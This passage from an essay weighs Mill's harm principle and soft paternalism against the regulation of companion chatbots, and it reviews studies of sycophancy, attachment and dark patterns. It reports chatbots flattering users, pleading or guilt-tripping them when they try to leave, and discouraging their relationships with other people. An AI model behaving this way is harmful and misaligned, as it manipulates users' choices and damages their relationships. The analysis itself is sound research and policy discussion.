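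The harm principle clearly covers injuries of this kind, because the victims did not consent. The plaintiffs still have to prove causation, since a person set on murder might have found a method elsewhere. But the case for requiring chatbots to refuse to help plan an attack does not depend on whether the plaintiffs win. Such a rule takes away no freedom that Mill would protect, and his principle supports it more strongly than it supports the suicide and self-harm protocols that all twelve state companion laws require.

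These cases are much weaker grounds for limiting ordinary companionship. To justify making chatbots less affectionate for everyone because a few users had attacked somebody, a legislature would need evidence that affection raises the risk of violence, and by how much. A list of lawsuits cannot provide that evidence. A duty to detect threats also has a drawback, because the provider would have to scan the conversations of millions of people who threaten nobody.

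The allegation about Mrs Gates's delusions also raises the possibility that a chatbot could turn one spouse against the other by accepting the first spouse's account of their marriage, without mentioning violence. Researchers have tested a mild version of this.

### How users treat the people close to them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of dubious behaviour. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all from cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

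Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effect of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read either a sycophantic reply or one that told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set the chatbot either to endorse the participant's behaviour about as often as commercial products do or to disapprove of it.

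Participants who got the sycophantic replies felt more certain they were right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the real ones, where the gap was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The 10% figure is the most relevant because those participants had a history with the other person. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a human made no significant difference to their judgements of the dispute, so disclosure alone may not solve this problem.

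Because Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read a neutral answer as approval, their experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Some of the gap may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been. The evidence for the "dependence" in the title is also limited. Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to consult it again, but they were stating an intention after one session.

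In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. By the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

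However, the two groups reported spending the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic chatbot seems to have changed how users felt about human company without reducing how much of it they had. The statistical analysis suggests that friends may have become less satisfying by comparison with the chatbot, even though they behaved as before. People in the neutral group felt clearly better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, while in the sycophantic group that difference had almost disappeared.

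Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether users came away thinking worse of the people they had discussed. In a separate experiment with 1,099 participants, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with a neutral one, did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Cheng and colleagues, although the two teams asked different questions. It adds to the suspicion that the disapproving chatbot produced part of the earlier effect.

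A third experiment measured people's willingness to confide in other humans. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version knew nothing about the user, another remembered the previous days' conversations, and a third had a summary of a long questionnaire the user had filled in beforehand. People who used the first two versions said they were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice afterwards than before. Users of the questionnaire version showed no such drop.

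Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to treat a chatbot as a substitute for a friend when it works from a questionnaire, because it seems more like a machine than one that remembers yesterday's conversation. This does not explain why comfort also fell among users of the version with no memory. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the fall could partly reflect users spending five days answering questions about their relationships.

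The outcomes in the three studies differ in how close they come to conduct.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Type of measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Willingness to repair a conflict | Intention | 10–28% lower with sycophantic replies |
| Cheng and colleagues | Apology or admission of fault in a letter to the other person | Behaviour within the experiment | 50% of letters, against 75% with disapproving replies |
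| Ibrahim and colleagues | Satisfaction with social interactions | Attitude | Slightly lower than with a neutral chatbot |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Time spent with other people | Conduct, as participants reported it | No detectable difference |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Comfort asking humans for advice | Attitude | Lower after five days with two of three chatbots |

The letters are the closest evidence of what people actually do, and the gap between them is large, but the analysis was exploratory, and writing a letter for a researcher is easier than apologising to someone. None of the three teams observed how participants treated anyone after the experiment. People often fail to act on their intentions, good or bad, so the effect on real relationships could be much smaller than the effect on the ratings. The effect could also grow over months of use, but three weeks is too short to tell.

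Even if the effect is real and some users do apologise less, Mill would call this a fault that their friends are entitled to point out, but nobody has a legal right to an apology. A chatbot's flattery also affects a user's sister only if the user decides to act on it, whereas second-hand smoke reaches a bystander's lungs whatever the smoker intends. The law does not restrict human friends for taking our side too readily, though they often do.

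Mill allowed others to press even unwelcome advice on an adult, as long as the adult made the final decision. A chatbot that asked how the sister might see the quarrel would be consistent with his view, and a public campaign about sycophancy probably would be too. A stronger measure would need evidence that chatbots lead people to breach duties the law already enforces, such as the care of children, and these experiments did not test for that.

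### Lost skills and lost company

Some critics worry mainly about what happens to people who get used to a companion that never quarrels. People learn to compromise, apologise and sit through a dull story partly because others object when they don't. Knox and colleagues describe "unconditional amiability", where a companion stays warm even towards a hostile user. They suggest that such a user gets no pushback to correct their behaviour and may become less tolerant of pushback from humans. Some products might also let users reset the companion to an earlier state after an argument, so they would never have to make amends.

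They present these as hypotheses for others to test, and they accept that companions might also improve people's relationships. A shy man, for example, could rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then handle the real one better. None of the three experiments measured social skills. The nearest result comes from another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, in which people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. That expectation is weak evidence of how well they would handle the conversation.

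A related worry is that AI partners could harm people who don't use them. If a third of the single adults in a town stopped dating because they preferred AI partners, the rest would have fewer people to date, which is an important loss they neither caused nor chose.

Mill would not have thought that a man who gives up dating for a companion chatbot violates the rights of the women he might have met, unless he had already made promises to one of them. Mill held that we may all choose the company we like best. He also rejected a complaint by the secretary of the Alliance, a temperance society, that the drink trade weakened a society from which he had a right to claim "mutual aid and intercourse". Mill called this principle monstrous because it would give everyone a claim on everyone else's moral and intellectual perfection.

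Mill's remarks on Sunday rest are more helpful to the critics. A weekly day off is a valuable custom, but it survives only if nearly everyone keeps it, because people who work on Sunday may force others to do the same. Mill thought the law could protect the custom by suspending most industry for the day. Someone might argue that going out to meet people is a similar custom. One neighbour staying in with a chatbot makes little difference, but if most do, the pub closes and the others have nowhere to go.

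Mill rejected this extension, saying that the argument covered work and gave no support to restrictions on how people spend their leisure. The two differ because a shop that opens on Sunday puts pressure on its competitors to open, while a neighbour who stays in leaves everyone else free to go out. Still, if chatbot use did leave other people with less company, the loss would be real, and a government could respond by paying for places where people can meet. There is little evidence so far that this is happening. Ibrahim and colleagues found no reduction in time spent with others, and a later section covers trials that measured loneliness, which are also relevant.

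### Costs that everyone pays

If heavy use of companion chatbots made some people depressed and public insurance paid for their treatment, taxpayers would bear part of the cost of a choice they had not made. The Alliance's secretary made the same argument about alcohol, complaining that the drink trade profited from a misery he was "taxed to support". Mill rejected it along with the secretary's other arguments.

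If shared health care costs justified regulating chatbot use, they would also justify regulating skiing, poor diets and overwork. Few people think sharing these costs gives the state that authority. The costs also fall on others only because a legislature decided to share them, and users never agreed to give up control of their private lives in exchange for insurance.

Mill accepted that everyone should bear a fair share of the burden of protecting society and its members from injury. If companion chatbots raised public spending, that principle might support a charge on the companies that sell them. A charge would recover the money and leave adults free to use the product, though perhaps at a higher price. The principle would not justify a ban unless the costs were too large for any reasonable charge to cover.

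Nobody could sensibly set such a charge at present, because it isn't clear that chatbots cost the public anything overall. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between users of the sycophantic chatbot and the other two. They also cite surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but anxious and depressed people may simply be more likely to start such conversations. If companion chatbots spared some users a visit to the doctor, they might even save the public money on balance.

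### Novels, monasteries and companions for sale

Defenders of chatbots can point out that people have always withdrawn from one another. Some spend their evenings with novels or model railways, and others give up marriage to enter a monastery. This leaves fewer people available for company, and a monk's family may grieve. Yet almost everyone would find it absurd to ban monasteries so that more men would be available to marry. If these forms of withdrawal are self-regarding, withdrawing to spend time with a chatbot should be too.

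A chatbot is a closer substitute for human company than a novel is. It can tell a user that she was right to stop speaking to her sister, and she may turn to it instead of her friends to feel understood. This makes it more plausible that chatbots change relationships, but it does not create a new duty, because her friends would have no legal complaint if a new neighbour had the same effect.

Scale matters more to policy, because few people become monks, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects could add up across hundreds of millions of chatbot users. If no single user owes strangers their company, it is hard to see how a million users could owe it together. But Mill's test includes definite damage to the public, and a large, well-measured loss might qualify even if no single user caused a noticeable part of it. Premise 4 concerns whether such combined losses can justify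 coercion.

Commercial design is a more serious difference, although the pursuit of profit is not enough by itself, since publishers and model shops also want their customers back. According to Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, companion companies differ because they sell the continuation of a relationship, so a user who stops paying may lose part of it. A publisher has no such hold on a reader who has finished a novel. A company that earns money for as long as a relationship lasts has a motive to weaken whatever competes with it, including the user's other relationships. Eom and colleagues therefore note that when a user comes to rely on a companion, some of the risk may fall on other people.

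There are signs that some chatbots discourage users' relationships with other people. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user whose companion had said several times that "he prefers I don't date anyone else". They also note that in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that he and his wife did not love each other. Microsoft had no obvious reason to want a search product to say this, and Knox and colleagues suggest that such talk may come partly from expressions of jealousy in a model's training data.

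If a company builds a product that works against a user's marriage, the spouse has a stronger complaint than the friends the user has abandoned. The company is then interfering in the relationship from outside, and the user may never have asked it to. A few American states, including North Carolina, still let people sue an outsider who destroys their spouse's affection for them, though most have abolished such claims. On this ground, a rule against companions that discourage users from seeing other people would be easier to defend than a general limit on companionship. The rule should exempt users who request the behaviour, since some adults knowingly choose it, as with the "possessive boyfriend" character that Character.AI has offered.

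For most users, however, commercial design affects them more than it affects other people. If a company designs a companion chatbot to be hard to leave, a person's continued use may affect only that person without being fully voluntary.

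## Whether the choice to keep using a chatbot is voluntary

Premise 3 is that adults use companion and advice chatbots voluntarily and with enough information. Few critics dispute this about the decision to start. Someone who downloads Replika out of curiosity, knowing that it is software, has made a free choice by any ordinary standard. Critics have more doubts about later decisions, such as opening the app for the two-hundredth evening in a row or continuing to chat ten minutes after typing "goodbye". If people keep using a chatbot because it misleads them or because they cannot stop, a law that intervenes may be soft paternalism, which most defenders of personal choice accept.

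### How a choice can fail to be voluntary

The standard account comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Harm to Self*, he argued that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially involuntary, or if it has to interfere briefly to find out whether it is. He built on Mill's example of a man who starts to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If he knows the risk and still wants to cross, Mill would let him.

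A false belief can undermine a choice. The man at the bridge acts on one, and so did the Florida pastor if, as he alleges, ChatGPT misled him about his symptoms. So can manipulation, when someone exploits a person's guilt or fear instead of giving them reasons. Compulsion keeps people doing something they are trying to stop, as nicotine addiction does to many smokers. Some people lack the capacity to decide, either permanently or during a short crisis. Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired chef who set out to meet a Meta chatbot, may have been one of them.

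Hardly any choice is free of these defects. People marry while infatuated and buy houses without knowing about the damp in the walls. Feinberg therefore asked whether a choice was voluntary *enough*, and he set a higher standard where the possible harm was more serious or harder to reverse. A slight defect hardly matters when someone stays in a conversation ten minutes longer than planned, but it matters a great deal when someone gives up a prescribed medicine on a chatbot's advice. Feinberg did not count a choice as involuntary merely because it was foolish, since soft paternalism would then justify everything that hard paternalism does.

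### Whether users endorse the desire to continue

Compulsion is hard to recognise from the outside, because a person who does the same thing every night may be hooked or may simply enjoy it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested a way to tell the difference in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He observed that people have desires about their own desires, as when a man wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't. Frankfurt imagined two addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his craving and fights it without success, while the other is glad of his and would try to revive it if it faded. Neither can stop, but Frankfurt thought that only the first takes the drug against his will.

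Suppose two women each spend three hours a night with a companion chatbot. One looks forward to it all day and is content with her evenings. The other keeps promising herself she will call her friends instead. On Frankfurt's test, only the second has a problem with her will, but a regulator who knew only how long each woman used the app could not tell them apart.

The test can fail because manipulation can shape a person's reflection. A sycophantic companion would probably reassure the first woman if she asked it whether three hours was too much. Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, therefore added that the reflection must be free of manipulation and deception. That condition is sensible but hard to check. The test is also inconclusive for the many users who have never thought about whether they want to feel drawn to their chatbot.

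Rini (2023), in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, warns that chatbots could gradually weaken people's capacity for reflection. Rini draws on the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that authority can damage the person who holds it. On this view, people learn to govern themselves by dealing with equals, who ask for reasons and make demands of their own. Someone who only gives orders never has to justify a whim and gradually loses the habit of questioning it. Parents can be tempted to treat small children this way. Rini calls chatbots "autonomy traps" because they will present everyone with the same temptation. They seem like people, do as they are told and rarely contradict the user.

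If Rini's prediction is right, it would weaken Mill's argument from individuality. However, Rini supports it with a philosophical argument, not measurements. The prediction is also about what may happen over years, so it does not show that anyone's current use is involuntary. Rini's remedy is for people to treat chatbots as if they were autonomous persons, even though they are not. A chatbot that sometimes disagreed would make that easier, but a legally required reminder that the chatbot is only software might make it harder.

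### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

The trial by Kirk and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on how the desire to keep using a chatbot develops. It starts from a distinction psychologists use in studying addiction, between *liking*, the pleasure a person takes in an activity, and *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can seek something more and more while enjoying it less.

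The researchers created five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers they could add to or subtract from the model's internal activity. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and impersonal. An instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but participants could have overridden it during the conversation.

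They then randomly assigned the 2,028 UK adults from their survey to the five versions. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed emotional and personal topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions roughly a month later.

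After the first conversation, participants rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by only about a sixth of a point per session, or roughly three points over the month. The rest of the change came from participants finding the cold versions more engaging over time. They found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout.

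Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Those with relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot scored 6 points higher on this measure, called separation distress. Scores rose by about 2 points a week in every group, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot, so some of it may be ordinary sadness at an ending.

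People who had used the warm versions also said they were about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after allowing for their initial intentions. Emotional conversations had a slightly larger effect. A single session had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later.

At the end, the researchers also offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time for no extra pay. In the four-week trial, 44% of participants accepted, and the odds of accepting were twice as high as among people who had a single session. The researchers did not assign people to these two groups at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

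Fading excitement and growing attachment are also normal in a long marriage, but Kirk and colleagues were concerned because participants' sense of being understood by the chatbot fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, even as they became sadder to leave it. The trial had no group that talked to a human stranger, so it is unclear whether that would have gone better.

Participants also got little lasting benefit from the warmth. They felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage faded too. After four weeks, the warm versions had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health, as measured by standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and well-being. People who discussed emotional topics ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. Comparison with the single-session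 group suggests that the policy conversations had helped a little and the emotional ones had no effect, though that comparison was not randomised either.

These results weaken one defence of continued use, that people come back because the chatbot is improving their lives. They do not refute it for everyone, because the sample represented the general population and ten minutes a day may do more for someone who has nobody else to talk to.

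The trial also produced evidence about false beliefs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, but by the end, people who had used warm versions were 5 points more inclined than the others to believe that AI systems are conscious, with feelings and self-awareness. Most participants still thought AI systems were not conscious. Even among participants whose chatbot had no memory of past conversations, those who used warm versions found it much more personalised. A notice that the user is talking to a machine would not correct either belief.

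### What the dependency figures mean

Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals, estimating whether each participant's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. That figure covers all participants, including those who spent the month discussing policy with a cold chatbot. To see how much the warmth contributed, the researchers compared the warm and cold versions and calculated a "number needed to harm", which epidemiologists use to express how many people must be exposed to a risk for one more person to be affected. The formula is:

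number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

If 23 people used a warm, relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more of them would show the pattern. This is a difference of a little over 4 percentage points, and the published odds ratio implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%. If 11 people had both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations, instead of a cold chatbot and policy debates, about one more would show it. That is a difference of about 9 points, with rates of roughly 27% and 18%.

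Nearly a fifth of the people in a comparison group, who discussed policy with a chatbot built to avoid relationships, also showed the pattern, so companionship cannot explain most of the 23.0%. Some of them may have been sorry to finish an interesting study. The classification also counted any rise in sadness and any fall in enjoyment, so someone whose scores each changed by one point was put in the same category as someone who had become miserable without the chatbot.

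For similar reasons, the pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction. A clinician would want to know whether a person had tried and failed to cut down, or had carried on despite serious harm to their health, work or relationships. The trial could not show this, because the researchers set the schedule, kept the conversations short and paid people to attend. In the individual analysis, they measured "wanting" with one question about sadness, which is different from a craving. Kirk and colleagues also point out that a larger dose of a drug typically deepens dependence, whereas attachment in their trial peaked with the moderately warm version and was lower with the warmest, which seems to have put people off. They suggest that the more likely problem for most users is that time with a chatbot displaces something better.

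Still, attachment peaked at a level of warmth close to that of the models companies already sell. On the researchers' scale, where 0 is the unaltered model and 1 is the warmest version, the peak was at 0.5 and the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28. A company could end up near the peak without aiming for attachment, because developers usually train models on people's reactions to short conversations, and warmth is most appealing at the beginning.

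### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

A user who says goodbye has decided to leave, and several companion apps try to change that decision. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps. They had an AI model play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, and collected 200 replies to that goodbye from each app. Two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

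Five of the six apps produced manipulative replies, at rates of 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claims that the chatbot would suffer, demands for an answer, and role-played attempts to hold the user back physically. Flourish, an app for mental well-being, produced no such replies, so they are evidently not necessary for a companion app.

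The researchers then tested these tactics in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each participant talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
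| Grabbing the user's arm, in role play | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people longer. The researchers report that engagement rose by up to 14 times, but the baseline was low, since people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply kept people for less than an extra minute and a half.

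Their reasons for staying matter more to premise 3. The researchers found no sign that people stayed because they expected to enjoy it. When the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, people stayed out of curiosity. The cruder tactics made people angry, and some stayed to object. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were also polite, reassuring the chatbot as they might reassure a friend who didn't want them to go.

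Curiosity is an ordinary motive, and nobody thinks a cliffhanger makes watching the next episode involuntary. But the viewer who keeps watching finds out what happens, whereas a chatbot that promises one more thing may have nothing to tell and may only be prolonging the conversation. A chatbot's claim to need the user is worse, because it appeals to the user's kindness with a need that the company has no good reason to think exists. This is closer to manipulation in Feinberg's sense. The harm is trivial over a minute or two. It could be considerable for someone who gets such a reply every night for a year, but the experiments did not test that.

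Competition may not solve the problem. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and said what they would do as customers. The plea and the grabbed arm made them much more inclined to give up the app and warn others. The hint, which had been the most effective tactic, did not significantly change either inclination. In a webinar on the research, De Freitas (2026) added that people who noticed the manipulative intent were less easily drawn in by curiosity. Telling users about the tactic might therefore protect some of them.

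Manipulation can also be built into an app's menus and prices. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five widely used companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher worked through each app from a script, paid for a subscription and tried to cancel it, and others annotated recordings of the sessions. The team found 276 "dark patterns", design features that steer users' choices or distort information to benefit the company at the user's expense.

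Some of these design techniques were familiar from other websites, such as a large button to subscribe and a tiny one to decline, or unclear instructions for cancelling. Others used the user's relationship with the chatbot. Replika, Linky and Paradot let users climb levels to unlock features such as greater "intimacy", and gave out in-app currency for logging in each day. Replika's character kept a diary of what it had supposedly done while the user was away. Linky mixed messages from AI characters with messages from apparent humans, and users could not always tell which was which.

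The researchers also told each companion that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". The companions on Replika and Linky asked for an explanation. HiWaifu's made a slightly reproachful remark and walked away.

Rauh and colleagues did not test how these features affect users, and the number of features is a poor measure of how serious each one is. Their annotators sometimes disagreed about where marketing ended and manipulation began. But the audit does provide good evidence about whether customers were well informed. Several apps obscured what a subscription included, and some claimed that their characters had "infinite" memory. Customers who believed such claims were choosing without enough information, even if they enjoyed the product.

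These findings also complicate Rini's description of chatbots as obedient. A companion may agree with everything its user says until the user tries to leave or stop paying.

### Users who describe addiction

Neither the trial nor the app audits followed people who believe they cannot stop using a chatbot, but some of these people write about it on Reddit. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and used a language model to find 8,207 interactions described in them. They then used the model to check for six signs adapted from the psychologist Mark Griffiths's well-known account of behavioural addiction: a chatbot that dominates the person's life, use to regulate mood, growing attachment, anxiety after quitting, disruption of daily life, and failed attempts to quit.

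Regulating mood was the most common sign. Disruption of daily life appeared in 25% of interactions where the AI acted as a coach, 19% as a guardian, and 17% as a friend. The figure for coaches suggests that people who use chatbots mainly for guidance can also run into difficulties, though one might expect romantic companions to cause the most trouble.

These percentages are shares of interactions that people chose to post about, so they don't measure how common addiction is among users. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit may over-represent heavy users and people with extreme experiences. In the largest community, they also selected posts for their popularity. Their model agreed with human judges about the signs of addiction only 80% of the time, and the signs can be mild. One person sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was left blushing and distracted at work. The researchers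 count this as two signs of addiction, though the same description would fit someone with a new crush.

In a more troubling post, one user described being anxious whenever they were away from their AI boyfriend, but feeling bad when they talked to him because he was fake. This user resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict because they have a strong desire that they do not fully endorse.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, also studied Reddit accounts. They identified 125 cases of "escapist role play", 86 of companionship and 13 of "epistemic rabbit holes", in which users were drawn to knowledge. Some people who were trying to cut down dreamed about using a chatbot. Role play may be especially hard to give up because it never has to end and users can generate any character or story they like.

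Such accounts show that some adults experience their use as a loss of control, so premise 3 is not true of everyone. To find out how many people are affected, researchers would need to ask a representative sample of users whether they had tried to stop and whether they were glad they wanted to continue. Kirk and colleagues asked people whether they would seek AI companionship again, but someone could expect to seek it again and still wish they wouldn't.

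### Attachment and manipulation

Defenders of companion chatbots can reply that attachment also makes human relationships hard to leave. Parents cannot simply decide to stop loving a difficult child, and people stay with a spouse through years they do not enjoy. Dog owners feel distress when they are separated from their dogs. If staying were involuntary whenever leaving would be painful, hardly any close relationship would be voluntary.

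De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, also argues that users form genuine attachments to companions and that these can be beneficial, although his own research is among the strongest evidence of manipulation. In research he describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet.

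He worries that companions can also exploit people's instinct to look after others. A user who leaves a companion that claims to be suffering gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. A husband's distress gives his wife a real reason to hesitate before leaving, but a companion's distress is simulated and gives its user no such reason. This is a good argument, though the evidence for it is incomplete. Appeals to guilt had no detectable effect in the farewell experiment, where people had known the chatbot for 15 minutes. De Freitas predicts that such appeals would affect users more if they were already attached, but this still needs testing.

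Defenders can also point out that most of Kirk and colleagues' participants did not show the dependency pattern, and that the largest group liked and wanted the chatbot more over time. This is a strong reply to the claim that companions are addictive for people in general. It is less helpful on whether users are well informed, since someone can enjoy a companion more every week while wrongly believing that it remembers them.

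Soft paternalism therefore supports banning manipulation much more strongly than it supports banning companion chatbots. A legislature could require chatbots to let users say goodbye without pressing them to stay, prohibit chatbots from claiming to suffer when a user cancels (unless the user has requested it), and require cancelling to be as easy as subscribing. Adults could still have AI partners under these rules. Most of the state companion chatbot laws apply their rules on emotional manipulation only to users who are minors, but Feinberg's argument also covers adults, because a manipulated adult's choice is not fully voluntary either.

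Warmth is a harder case because people in Kirk and colleagues' trial found the moderately warm version most appealing and also grew most attached to it. A regulator could not easily reduce the attachment without also removing what people enjoyed. A user who understands this and still prefers a warm chatbot is choosing voluntarily, so an adjustable warmth setting would respect that choice better than a legal limit.

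Removing a companion could also cause the distress regulators hope to prevent. When Replika withdrew erotic role play in 2023, users' Reddit posts became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health, according to the research De Freitas describes. People who want to stop but cannot might get more help from a limit they set themselves. If a user asked a companion in the morning to end their conversation at eleven that night, the law could require it to do so, even if the user had changed their mind by then.

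## How individual risks add up, and what has been measured

A legislator can accept that a chatbot is safe for almost everyone and still want to restrict it, because a tiny risk to each of a hundred million people will injure thousands of them. According to Premise 4, many permissible choices taken together give the state no new ground for coercion. The dispute is partly ethical, since philosophers disagree about whether harms to different people can be added together, and partly about how much good and harm chatbots do.

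### Small risks in large populations

The legislator's reasoning comes from public health. Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, gave the classic account of it in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). He distinguished between why one person gets a disease and another does not, and why the disease is as common as it is in a population. The answers can differ. Rose observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared sick people with healthy ones would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because both groups would smoke the same amount.

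A "high-risk" strategy for preventing illness means finding and protecting the people most likely to fall ill, while a "population" strategy means lowering everyone's risk, usually by a little. Rose used Down's syndrome to show why the high-risk strategy may miss most cases. Mothers aged 40 and over had by far the highest risk of having an affected baby, but they had only 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had about half of the affected babies because they had most of all babies born.

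Some invented figures show how this might apply to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million low-risk users and seriously harms 1 in 10,000 of them each year. Suppose it also has 200,000 much more vulnerable users, whose yearly risk is 2%.

| | Low-risk users | High-risk users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 100,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Yearly risk to each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Cases of harm | 10,000 | 4,000 |
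| Cases prevented by cutting the risk by a fifth | 2,000 | 800 |
| Users covered for each case prevented | 50,000 | 250 |

Together, the low-risk users suffer most of the harm, although each is 200 times less likely to be harmed than a high-risk user. A rule that cut the risk by a fifth would prevent 2,000 cases among them, but the chance of it sparing any one user from harm would be only 1 in 50,000. Nearly all of them would be restricted without benefiting. Rose called this the prevention paradox, in which a measure that brings large benefits to a population offers little to each person in it.

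A measure that halved the risk for the vulnerable 200,000 would also prevent 2,000 cases without affecting the other 100 million, so the example does not show that a rule for everybody is best. The choice depends on whether anyone can find the vulnerable users. Rose was doubtful about this in medicine. In a British heart disease project, men with known risk factors had more heart attacks than average, but 93% of them went five years without one. A chatbot company has more information than a doctor who sees a patient once a year, because it holds the user's conversations. However, searching those conversations for signs of vulnerability means that every user loses some privacy.

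Rose also warned that a small side effect can cancel the benefit of a measure that covers a whole population. In one large trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although it caused fatal complications in only about 1 person in 1,000 each year. He therefore had few worries about removing an unusual exposure, such as cigarette smoke, but wanted good evidence of safety before anyone added a new form of protection. By that standard, shutting off a companion for 24 hours after its user mentions self-harm needs stronger evidence of safety than stopping a chatbot from pleading with users who say goodbye, because the shutoff adds a protection instead of removing an exposure. If the shutoff endangered 1 user in 10,000, probably nobody would notice.

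A product can leave most of its users unharmed and still be responsible for nearly all cases of a disease. Michael Marmot gives the example of smoking in *Economic and social determinants of disease*. In a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7% of the variation in who died of lung cancer, since most smokers do not die of it. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. Defenders of chatbots often point out that most users come to no harm, but this can be true of a harmful product as well as a safe one.

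### Whether anyone bears the sum

Rose's arithmetic adds up harms to different people, and some philosophers doubt that the total means anything. In *The Problem of Pain* (1940), the writer C. S. Lewis observed that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody in the room suffers twice the pain. John Rawls raised a related objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which philosophers call the separateness of persons. A patient may sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Rawls argued that utilitarians reason about society in the same way, imposing losses on some people for the sake of gains to others, as if everyone were one person.

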